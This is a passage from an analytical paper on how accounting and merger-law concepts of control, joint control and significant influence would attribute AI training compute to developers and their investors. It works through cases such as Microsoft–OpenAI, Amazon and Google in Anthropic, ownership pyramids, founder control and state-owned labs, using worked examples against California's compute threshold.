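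More than a year after Stargate was announced, the company had hired no staff and wasn't actively developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which cites reporting by The Information. The partners had argued about who was responsible for what, and OpenAI made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank instead. By April 2026, Stargate had become a "catchall brand" for OpenAI's data centre plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy business, SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

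Even under the original plan, OpenAI would have trained the models on Stargate's hardware. The training operations would all have counted toward OpenAI's total if they were assigned to the chips' user, but toward Stargate's if they were assigned to the chips' owner. In the second case, if Stargate had been a joint venture, the equity method would have kept the operations out of both OpenAI's and SoftBank's totals.

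### Noetra

Noetra, a Japanese company, is a better example because it plans to train models itself. SoftBank Corp., NEC, Sony and Honda founded it and each took a stake of more than 10%, according to The Nation Thailand's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026). By July 2026 it had 44 investors, and its research team was mostly engineers on loan from its members and other organisations. It will first use computing infrastructure run by Japanese providers and expects to open its own site, with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, in June 2028.

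Those chips could take Noetra past 10^26 operations without help from its owners. Even if each were no faster than an H100, at about 10^15 operations per second, and ran at 40% utilisation, they would need only about 105 days:

10^26 / (27,500 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 9.1 million seconds

Rubin chips are much faster than H100s, so the real time would be shorter. If Noetra did the whole run itself, its own count would be enough, and nobody would need to work out whether its founders had joint control. The founders would have joint control if they had to agree unanimously on Noetra's budget and research, but not if any large enough group of shareholders could decide.

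Ownership would matter more if Noetra started from a model that one of its members had already trained. Noetra's own count would leave out the member's operations, while Casper and colleagues' definition would include them if the member and Noetra were in formal partnership. But banks and life insurers also participate in Noetra. Treating them as part of the developer wouldn't add any operations to the count, but it could make an insurer answerable for a model it had only helped to finance.

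## Minority stakes in AI developers

Some of the largest shareholders in AI developers have neither control nor joint control. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic. All three also sell computing power to the developers they have invested in, so they may have more say over training than their shares alone would give them. A count based on control would still attribute none of the developers' training compute to them.

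### Significant influence

Under IAS 28, an investor has significant influence over a company if it can take part in the company's financial and operating policy decisions but doesn't control them, alone or jointly. An investor with at least 20% of the votes is presumed to have significant influence, and one with less is presumed not to, though clear evidence can overturn either presumption. Signs of influence include a board seat, large transactions between the two companies, exchanges of managers and the supply of essential technical information.

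A cloud company that supplies most of a developer's chips almost certainly has large transactions with it, so it might have significant influence with 15% of the votes. A pension fund with 15% and no other connection to the developer probably wouldn't.

A company under an investor's significant influence is the investor's associate, and the investor accounts for it by the equity method, as it would for a joint venture. Passing 20% can change how the investor values its stake, but under the control rule the investor still counts none of the company's training compute.

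### From nothing to everything

Suppose Alder owns 27% of Cedar, which has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. If Alder doesn't control Cedar, Alder's control count is 0. Its equity-share count is 0.27 × 2 × 10^26 = 5.4 × 10^25. If Alder does control Cedar, perhaps through a contract that lets it appoint Cedar's management, its control count is the full 2 × 10^26.

| Alder's votes | Other shareholders | Control count | Equity-share count |
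|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One with 90% | 0 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 27% | One with 73% | 0 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| 45% | Two with 26% each, three with 1% each | 0 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 48% | Thousands, none above 1% | 2 × 10^26 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 51% | Any | 2 × 10^26 | 1.02 × 10^26 |

The 45% and 48% rows use the IASB's examples on control without a majority. Alder's stake is only three percentage points larger in the 48% row, but its control count rises from zero to twice California's threshold, mainly because of who holds the other shares.

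The equity-share count rises smoothly but takes a long time to reach a threshold. If the investor's stake is s, the developer's operations are c and the threshold is T, the investor's share exceeds the threshold only when

c > T / s

With a 27% stake, Alder's share exceeds California's threshold only if c is above 3.7 × 10^26. A run as large as Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26, would give Alder a share of 1.35 × 10^26.

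### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best-documented case, because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent fifteen months investigating whether it amounted to control. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $10 billion in January 2023 and two further amounts that the published decision omits. These investments totalled over $13 billion and made Microsoft OpenAI's largest investor.

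Microsoft received few formal powers in return for its investment. Its voting rights covered little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor, and it had no right to appoint a director. From December 2023 to July 2024 it could send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

The commercial contracts gave Microsoft much more. Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of computing power for OpenAI's research, products and API for outside developers. It also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, including technology related to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI kept the same rights, so both companies could sell products based on its models.

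### Material influence in UK merger law

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. A controlling interest is outright legal control, de facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy in practice, and material influence is the ability to affect that policy without determining it. The CMA can review a deal when an investor reaches any of these levels or moves up from one to the next. Material influence is fairly close to significant influence in accounting. De facto control resembles the power an investor can have under IFRS 10 without a majority of the votes, though the UK test doesn't require exposure to returns.

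Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It was too late for the CMA to review that influence, so the investigation focused on whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

The CMA opened its investigation after the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. It then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to resign. Within four days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to take him back. The CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it also gave much of the credit to OpenAI's executives and staff. It described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

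Internal documents showed Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to influence OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA also found that Microsoft could use its supply of computing power to pressure OpenAI. But OpenAI had found other investors, borrowed from a group of banks and made a deal with Apple. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal on most new capacity. In March, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, so the CMA had no jurisdiction over the partnership.

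The CMA's finding on Microsoft and OpenAI was narrow. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reported that a CMA director wrote that the decision wasn't "a clean bill of health" on competition, and that critics linked it to political pressure on the authority. The published text of the decision omits much of the evidence on how Microsoft used its rights, so outsiders cannot easily judge how close the case was.

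The most relevant finding for a compute law is that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. Microsoft's influence over training was more indirect. For example, it let OpenAI build additional capacity with other suppliers, but required OpenAI to use some of that capacity mainly for training. Microsoft could therefore affect how much OpenAI trained, and on whose chips, without choosing the models.

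A group rule that depended on an inquiry like the CMA's would also usually produce its answer too late. The inquiry took fifteen months, in which a developer could complete five 90-day training runs one after another, while the EU's deadline for notification is two weeks. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, and later gave examples of the levers Microsoft had used. The contracts changed while the CMA was still examining them.

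### Microsoft and OpenAI since the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Vaithyanathan (2026) writes in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal. The 27% is a share of the equity, calculated as if all convertible interests had become shares. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board, so the 27% isn't a share of the votes for the board, and the 20% presumption doesn't automatically apply. Microsoft's commercial ties might still establish significant influence.

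Those ties have grown even though the exclusivity has ended. *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, a summary of Microsoft's annual report by the Polish technology site CentrumXP, reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and still held 27% of the company. A contract change in April allowed OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud, but OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft and OpenAI now depend on each other, since an investor that gets a ninth of its sales from one customer has a reason to keep supplying it.

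Microsoft has accounted for its stake in OpenAI by the equity method, and its accounts are of little use for counting operations. Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $35.8 billion for the quarter to June 2026, or $35.3 billion excluding the effect of its OpenAI investments. Its annual report lists equity-method investments totaling $12.0 billion, while CentrumXP gives a value of $135 billion for the OpenAI stake alone. Neither of these investment values depends on how many operations OpenAI performed. If OpenAI trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, Microsoft would be in Alder's position, with a control count of 0 and an equity-share count of 5.4 × 10^25.

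### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's investors have even less voting power. Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% when its shares began trading in November 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion.

All of these shares are Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a public share sale, Class N shares have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. A company set up by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the directors. Amazon and Google therefore don't control Anthropic under IFRS 10, and the 20% presumption wouldn't apply even if they owned far more of this stock.

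Amazon may come to own more of Anthropic. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), it lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for notes it can convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. The public paid $83 a share. Amazon has converted only some of the notes, and converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6%. But Lichtenberg reports that Amazon can convert only while it holds no more than 12%, a cap it chose not to waive. The cap presumably uses a different measure of ownership, since Amazon already holds 14.6%.

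The IFRS 10 rule on options to acquire votes has no effect here, because Amazon's notes convert into non-voting Class N shares. These generally become voting shares only when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could not vote them itself.

The notes do, however, substantially affect an equity-share count. If Anthropic trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, an equity-share rule would attribute 7.3 × 10^25 of them to Amazon based on its current shares, which is below California's threshold. Counting the notes as converted would raise Amazon's share to 1.18 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The rule would therefore have to specify whether to count the notes as converted.

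According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if Google's latest $10 billion purchase had taken it past an agreed ownership limit, Google would have received fewer Anthropic shares and put the remaining money into a note. Anthropic would have received the same funding either way. These terms show how easily a large investor can keep its percentage below a threshold, though nobody seems to have written them with compute laws in mind.

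### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Without votes or a contract giving it power over Scale's business, Meta wouldn't have to consolidate the company under IFRS 10, even with a 49% stake.

Scale is an awkward case for any count of operations because its main business is preparing training data, much of it through human labelling. That work may improve a model considerably while adding almost nothing to its training compute. An equity-share count would assign Meta 49% of Scale's training compute and full consolidation would assign it all, but either amount would be small.

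Even if Scale did use a lot of computing power for Meta, Meta's stake in Scale might not affect the count. If Scale used 4 × 10^24 operations to generate private synthetic data for one of Meta's models, the European Commission's guidelines would include all of them in that model's total, whether Meta owned 49% of Scale or none of it.

### What competition authorities have done

Vaithyanathan reviews how competition authorities have treated deals between AI labs and large technology companies since late 2023. She counts eight transactions in four jurisdictions, but the article names only six different deals. More than one authority examined some of them.

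| Authority | Deals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Microsoft–OpenAI, Microsoft–Mistral, Amazon–Anthropic | Outside merger law |
| UK | Microsoft–Inflection | Reviewed and cleared |
| Germany | Microsoft–OpenAI | Outside merger law |
| Brazil | Nvidia–Run:ai, Microsoft–Mistral, Google–Character.AI | Outside merger law |
| Brazil | Microsoft–Inflection | Review ordered under a discretionary power |
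| EU | Microsoft–Inflection | Referral procedure closed |

Her explanation is that merger law tests whether one company has gained lasting power over another's decisions, while power over AI labs builds up through minority stakes, computing contracts and access to boards. She also argues that companies design their deals to avoid crossing a known legal boundary. She accepts that a test broad enough to cover this kind of influence would also cover ordinary investment, and that regulators would need new ways to tell the two apart.

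Most of the outcomes in the table fit her argument, but Microsoft–Inflection fits it less well. Microsoft hired many of Inflection's staff and made related agreements with the company, and both the UK and Brazil found ways to review the deal. A control count would handle much of it easily, because anything those people later trained at Microsoft would be Microsoft's own work.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A year later its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes, shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exclusivity.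 The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information.

Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it opened the study, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Her concern, like Vaithyanathan's, is competition. A lab can depend on a cloud company enough to harm competition and still decide for itself what to train.

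### Investors who supply the chips

The argument for counting minority stakes is that money and chips determine how large a training run can be. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that cloud providers may put their own needs, or those of other customers, first. A supplier can postpone a training run by delaying delivery of 100,000 chips, without using any voting rights.

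The funding can have conditions too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. A lab that has to reach a revenue target might train a model that will sell soon and postpone slower research. But the targets are blacked out in the published contracts, and Rijo reports no case of an investor choosing a training run.

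Anthropic also has several suppliers of computing power, including Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Broadcom leases it chips and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent. Each supplier probably has less power over training than a sole supplier would. The CMA similarly decided that OpenAI's new sources of computing power had reduced its reliance on Microsoft.

The totals would also be absurd if each investor counted all the operations of every company over which it has some influence. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies had bought $26 billion of its non-voting shares alongside the public offering: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. With Amazon, eight business partners own part of Anthropic. If each of them counted all of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, their totals and Anthropic's own would add up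 to 1.8 × 10^27, nine times the number of operations actually performed. Nvidia would be responsible for the whole model even though it paid $10 billion for less than 1% of the company.

An equity-share count avoids double counting because the stakes add up to 100%. But without a minimum holding, it would assign operations to every pension fund that owns Anthropic's shares. A minimum of 20% of the votes would exempt the funds, but it would also exempt Amazon and Google. A minimum based on economic ownership would work better. EU rules on company size already count holdings of 25% to 50% in proportion. However, a 20% economic minimum would still exempt Amazon today unless the rule also counted its notes.

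A law could instead focus on specific rights, treating an investor as sharing responsibility for a model if the investor could require or forbid a particular training run, choose the model's purpose, or take the weights and continue training them. Microsoft's licence might meet the last condition, depending on its terms. A fund with a 30% stake and none of these rights would have no duties. Regulators would have to read the contracts, but they could ask for them when a developer reported a model, without first deciding who controlled the company.

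Disclosure would be a lighter option. IFRS 12, the standard on disclosing interests in other entities, already requires an investor to publish summary financial figures for each important associate. A compute law could similarly require large investors to list the developers over which they have significant influence, without adding those developers' operations to their own. Regulators would learn which large investors influence each developer without anyone having to apportion a model among them.

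### When a minority stake changes the result

In most cases the developer crosses the threshold alone. Cedar trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so it is already a frontier developer under California's law, and the model is covered whether or not Alder's 27% stake is counted. Alder's share of the operations would be 5.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, so counting it wouldn't make Alder answerable as well.

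A minority stake can matter when the investor and the developer both work on one model. Let a be the investor's own operations and c the developer's, with neither above the threshold T. An equity-share count takes the investor over the threshold only if

a + s · c > T

Since c is at most T, a must exceed (1 − s) × T. With a 27% stake and California's threshold, Alder must have performed more than 7.3 × 10^25 operations itself. If Alder performs 8 × 10^25 and Cedar 9 × 10^25, Alder's equity-share count is 1.04 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If Alder performs 7 × 10^25 and Cedar the same as before, Alder's count is only 9.4 × 10^25, although training the model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations in total. A project count would put both models over the threshold and wouldn't require information about who owned Cedar.

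California's revenue test is likely to matter more often. Suppose Cedar has $40 million in revenue and Alder has $3 billion. If "control" has its IFRS 10 meaning and Alder's 27% stake comes without other powers, Alder, like Rowan's owners, isn't an affiliate. Cedar would then be a frontier developer but not a large one, even if Alder had paid for nearly all of Cedar's training.

A court could reach the opposite result by treating material influence as control, but that would stretch the word well beyond its usual meaning. Because California's definition of an affiliate also includes companies under common control, OpenAI would then be an affiliate of LinkedIn and every other Microsoft subsidiary. OpenAI's status would not change, since its own revenue is far above $500 million, but any small lab with one influential shareholder could become a large developer.

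Minority stakes would matter most under a threshold on a company's total research spending. If Alder spends $900 million a year on AI research and Cedar spends $600 million, neither reaches the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. An equity-share rule would add 27% of Cedar's spending to Alder's, for a total of $1.06 billion. The law would then cover Alder but not Cedar, because Cedar owns no part of Alder, even if Cedar trained the more capable models.

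## Ownership chains, founders and foundations

A shareholder can control a developer completely while owning a much smaller share of it than Microsoft owns of OpenAI. One way is through a pyramid, a chain of companies in which each controls the next.

Suppose Alder owns 51% of Birch, Birch owns 51% of Hazel, and Hazel owns 51% of Maple, which trains models. Outside investors own the rest of each company. Alder chooses Birch's board, Birch's board chooses Hazel's, and Hazel's chooses Maple's, so Alder can decide what Maple trains. But if Maple pays out €100 and each company passes on everything it receives, Hazel gets €51, Birch gets €26 and Alder gets about €13. Alder's economic interest in Maple is the product of the three stakes:

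0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 13.3%

*Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) points out that a longer chain can make this interest as small as the controller likes. With ten links of 51%, it would be about 0.12%.

### Counting down a chain

Alder and Maple now work on the same model. Alder performs 2 × 10^25 operations and Maple 9 × 10^25. Because Alder controls every company in the chain, its control count is 1.1 × 10^26, above California's threshold. An equity-share count divides Maple's operations as follows:

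| Holder | Economic interest in Maple | Share of Maple's operations |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 13.3% | 1.19 × 10^25 |
| Birch's outside investors | 12.7% | 1.15 × 10^25 |
| Hazel's outside investors | 25.0% | 2.25 × 10^25 |
| Maple's outside investors | 49.0% | 4.41 × 10^25 |

Alder's equity-share count is therefore only about 3.2 × 10^25. This method attributes nearly four times as many of Maple's operations to its outside investors as to Alder, although Hazel can outvote those investors on everything. For Alder's share of Maple's training to reach 10^26 by itself, Maple would have to use about 7.5 × 10^26 operations on one model, 50% more than the largest known training run.

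The control count is clearly better here. It follows who gives the orders, and a controller with a smaller economic interest has more reason to put its private benefit first. Bebchuk and colleagues consider a controller choosing between two projects, where the worse one brings the controller a private benefit worth 3% of that project's value. A controller with half the economic interest picks the worse project only if the better one is worth less than 3% more. With a 10% interest, that threshold rises to 27%. The same formula gives just under 20% for Alder's 13.3% interest.

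Skipping a safety test could be such a choice if Alder alone benefited from having the model early. Alder would bear only 13.3% of any fine that Maple paid. An equity-share count would assign Alder the fewest operations in the structures where it has the least to lose.

### How common pyramids are

In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1998), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer traced the owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. They looked for anyone who held more than 20% of the votes, either directly or through a chain in which every link was above 20%. On average, 36% of the companies had no such owner. Of the companies that had one, 26% belonged to pyramids. This share was 31% in countries that protected small shareholders poorly and 18% in countries that protected them well.

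The data are mostly from 1995 and 1996, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. Pyramids are probably less important for American developers. Sixteen of the 20 largest American companies in the sample had no controlling owner, and taxes on dividends between companies stopped the spread of American pyramids in the 1930s.

Owners can get a similar result from cross-holdings, in which companies own shares in each other. Suppose Alder owns 20% of Birch and 20% of Hazel, and Birch and Hazel each own 31% of the other. Alder and its allies then have 51% of the votes in each company. To find Alder's economic interest x in either one, an equity-share count has to solve an equation, because part of each company's profit goes round in a circle:

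x = 0.20 + 0.31x, so x ≈ 29%

A control count only has to include each company's operations once. But the decision about control is circular too, because Alder can use Hazel's votes in Birch only if it already controls Hazel, and Birch's votes in Hazel only if it already controls Birch. An accountant would have to assess Hazel and Birch together.

### Chains of 30% stakes

With 30% at each link instead of 51%, Alder's economic interest in Maple falls to 2.7%, and whether it controls Maple depends on the other shareholders. Bebchuk and colleagues exclude control that exists only because the other shares are dispersed, yet one of their main examples seems to depend on it. Li Ka-shing's family held 35% of Cheung Kong, which held 44% of Hutchison Whampoa. The family therefore had about a 15% economic interest in Hutchison and no majority at either link.

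A 30% stake is a majority of the votes cast when turnout is below 60%. If turnout is usually 55% at Birch, Hazel and Maple, and all the other shareholders are small, Alder might control all three. The evidence would be much weaker, though, than in the IASB's example of a 48% holder.

Now a pension fund buys 20% of Maple from the small shareholders and votes at every meeting. If the remaining small shareholders vote as often as before, the other votes cast rise from 25% to about 38% of the total. That exceeds Hazel's 30%, so Hazel no longer controls Maple, and Alder stops counting Maple's operations. If the fund had bought 20% of Birch instead, Alder would have lost control of Birch, Hazel and Maple, even though the ownership of Hazel and Maple had not changed.

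The judgement about control also has to be right at every link in the ownership chain. If two accountants would agree about any single link 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree about all three links in a three-link chain only 73% of the time. IFRS 10 makes this worse for a regulator because it treats unclear control as no control, so one unclear link removes every company below it from the group.

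A fixed percentage would be easier to apply, but it can miss obvious control. La Porta and colleagues describe Barrick Gold, whose founder, Peter Munk, was its chairman and chief executive. He held 79.7% of the votes in Horsham, which held 16.3% of Barrick. They write that Munk evidently controlled Barrick, but he counts as its controlling owner only under their alternative 10% rule, not their 20% rule. Samsung Electronics also has a controlling owner under the 10% rule but not the 20% rule.

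Aminadav and Papaioannou, in *Corporate Control Around the World*, applied a more flexible measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, to over 40,000 listed companies in 127 countries. Suppose shareholders join a coalition one at a time. Each shareholder's score is the fraction of all possible orders in which its votes create the majority. A 30% holder scores zero if a single other holder has 70%, but 3/8 if seven others have 10% each. A regulator could calculate this from a share register, but would still have to decide what score amounts to control. The basic index also assumes that everybody votes.

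### A founder at the top

In the examples so far, a company has controlled each group. Suppose a founder, Ash, personally owns 80% of Alder and 80% of Cedar, and each company performs 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model. Ash controls both companies, but neither controls the other. IFRS 10 applies to a company or other entity that reports as a parent, and Ash is a person who publishes no consolidated accounts. Alder and Cedar are therefore in separate groups with 6 × 10^25 operations each, both below California's threshold.

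If Ash moves the shares into a holding company, that company controls Alder and Cedar, and the group's total is 1.2 × 10^26. Ash could take the shares out again before the next training run, and would choose the same boards either way.

California's definition of an affiliate avoids this problem because it includes companies "under common control", whoever controls them. Alder and Cedar are affiliates, so their revenues count together, but their operations are still counted separately. A compute law could extend the wording to operations and allow a person to be at the top of a group.

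A rule for counting compute would also have to deal with families. La Porta and colleagues assume that all members of a family vote together, which is reasonable for statistics but harsh as a legal presumption. If Ash owned Alder and Ash's sister owned Cedar, the two siblings might cooperate closely or not speak to each other. IFRS 10 would combine their votes only if one was acting for the other.

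### Elon Musk's companies

Until recently, Musk's companies were a good example of a group with a person at the top. His AI company, xAI, bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. California's law had taken effect a month before SpaceX bought xAI, and for that month the two companies were affiliates under its definition, even though neither was the other's parent.

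xAI is now a subsidiary of SpaceX, so an accounting rule would include xAI's operations in SpaceX's total. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), filed for its June listing, also recasts SpaceX's earlier accounts to include xAI and X, because the mergers were between "entities under common control". American accounting therefore does recognise control by a person, but in this case only once the companies have combined.

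Applying the same method to training would add xAI's earlier computing operations to SpaceX's count, including those used to train Grok 4 before SpaceX owned xAI. A per-model threshold requires earlier operations to be counted when a company changes owners during a training run.

Musk's control of SpaceX is easy to establish. Gerut (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger* that Musk owns 45% of the company and has about 82% of its votes. The difference comes from Class B shares, which have ten votes each. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5.33 billion Class B shares and 8.25 billion Class A shares, which have one vote each, so Class B makes up 39% of the shares but about 87% of the votes. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board.

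Tesla is much harder to classify. Musk is its chief executive and owns about 20%, which would be a majority of the votes cast only if turnout fell below 40%. The Business Times' *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) says the two companies have long shared executives and other resources, and they are developing a chip plant together, called Terafab. Accountants would treat these links as evidence of control but give more weight to the votes. Tesla has also invested $2 billion in SpaceX, far too little to give it influence over a company worth about $2 trillion.

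SpaceX and Tesla may settle the question themselves by merging. According to The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026), five independent directors were negotiating a merger in late November without Musk. This is some evidence that he doesn't run Tesla as he likes, though a controlling shareholder with a conflict of interest might also stand aside. Gerut reports that the deal would need the support of a majority of all Tesla's shares, which Musk called "quite a high hurdle".

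Suppose that, before any merger, SpaceX performed 8 × 10^25 operations on a model and Tesla performed 4 × 10^25 on the same model. An IFRS count would keep the two figures separate. A common-control count would combine them into 1.2 × 10^26 if Musk controls Tesla and keep them separate if he doesn't. The project count would be 1.2 × 10^26 whether or not he controls Tesla.

Tesla's status hardly affects the result of California's revenue test, because SpaceX's AI business alone had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter. The common-control wording would matter more for a new company. If Musk founded and controlled a startup that had no revenue but trained a frontier model, SpaceX's revenue would immediately make the startup a large frontier developer.

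### The OpenAI Foundation

Some owners have power over a developer without the usual profit motive. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's business. That gives it power over the budget, the choice of models and everything else the board decides.

The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would hold about 26% of the business, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. New share issues since then may have reduced the percentage, but IFRS 10 doesn't require a large stake. The foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value, which is a variable return, and the foundation can use its power over the board to affect that value. Under IFRS 10, it would almost certainly control OpenAI, even though it must use the money for charitable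 purposes.

This adds no operations to the count, because the foundation doesn't train models. An equity-share count would, oddly, assign the foundation slightly less compute than Microsoft, although only the foundation can replace the board. If OpenAI trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the foundation's 26% would be 5.2 × 10^25 and Microsoft's share would be 5.4 × 10^25.

### Anthropic's trust

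Anthropic has separated power from profit more completely. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says these shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The trust now elects four of the seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders' company can fill the other three seats with its majority of the general vote.

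Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share has any claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed the trust to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees choose their own successors, so no shareholder can gain influence by appointing trustees.

A right to elect most of the board normally gives its holder power. But the IASB's *Appendix B Application guidance* (2024) also requires variable returns for control, and the trust seems to have none. Counting progress toward Anthropic's public mission as a return would make the term much broader, because every charity would then earn returns from doing good. The more natural reading is that the trust doesn't control Anthropic.

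Unlike the trust, the founders own shares with economic value, so they have variable returns, but they can't elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's power is weaker than its four seats suggest. The founders would still need the employees' support, which counts against saying they control the company alone. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so control could pass to the trust without anyone buying shares.

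It is therefore quite possible that nobody controls Anthropic in the IFRS 10 sense. Anthropic does describe itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, but those rules use a different test.

None of this affects the count for Anthropic's own models, because Anthropic is the parent of its group whether or not anyone controls it, and it counts everything that it and its subsidiaries train. The returns requirement would be a problem if one trust elected the boards of two labs. Like Elm's three labs, the two labs would probably have no common parent under IFRS 10, even though the trust could replace both boards if it disliked what they were training. A compute law could count the two labs together by dropping the returns requirement for owners that can appoint a majority of the board.

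### States as owners

Governments can control companies too. La Porta and colleagues found that states controlled 18% of the large companies in their sample. The share was 70% in Austria and 45% in Singapore. The true figures were higher, because the sample left out companies that states owned entirely.

A state is much like Ash. If a ministry owns two labs directly, neither is the other's parent, and an IFRS count treats them separately. If a state holding company owns them instead, it is an ordinary parent, and the count adds their operations together. Governments may publish consolidated accounts, but generally under public-sector standards rather than IFRS.

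A common-control rule has the opposite problem, because a state may control hundreds of companies that have little to do with each other. Suppose a state-owned lab with no revenue trains a frontier model, and the same state owns a railway that earns $5 billion a year. If a state can be a controlling "person" under California's law, the railway's revenue makes the lab a large frontier developer. That may be acceptable, since the state can afford a safety framework. But the lab would need to know which companies the state controls, and the state might not want to tell it.

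Adding up state companies' computing operations causes fewer problems than adding up their revenue, because a state railway adds nothing to the total unless it helps to train the model. A law could therefore group state companies together when counting a model's training operations and still use a narrower group for revenue. IAS 24, the accounting standard on related parties, contains a similar compromise, which lets companies under the same state disclose less about their transactions with each other.

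### Control by contract in China

Some Chinese technology groups contain companies in which the parent owns no shares. China limits foreign ownership in parts of its internet industry, but many of its technology companies have raised money through parents registered abroad. A common solution is for Chinese citizens, often the founders, to own the company that holds the restricted licence and to sign contracts with a subsidiary of the foreign parent.

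Under the contracts, the licensed company usually pays most of its profit to the subsidiary as service fees. Its shareholders usually give the subsidiary their votes, pledge their shares to it, and grant it an option to buy those shares if the law ever permits. The parent then has power over the licensed company, variable returns from it, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns. Tencent, which reports under IFRS, consolidates companies on this basis. Groups that report under American rules usually consolidate them through the variable interest model, so people often call these companies variable interest entities (VIEs).

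Suppose Alder controls Birch through such contracts. Alder performs 4 × 10^25 operations on a model and Birch performs 7 × 10^25. The control count is 1.1 × 10^26. The equity-share count is 4 × 10^25, because Alder owns 0% of Birch. Equity-share counting assigns all of Birch's training to founders who have signed away their votes and most of the profit. If Alder held Birch through a chain of majority stakes instead, the equity-share count would be less wrong, because it would include some of Birch's training however long the chain was.

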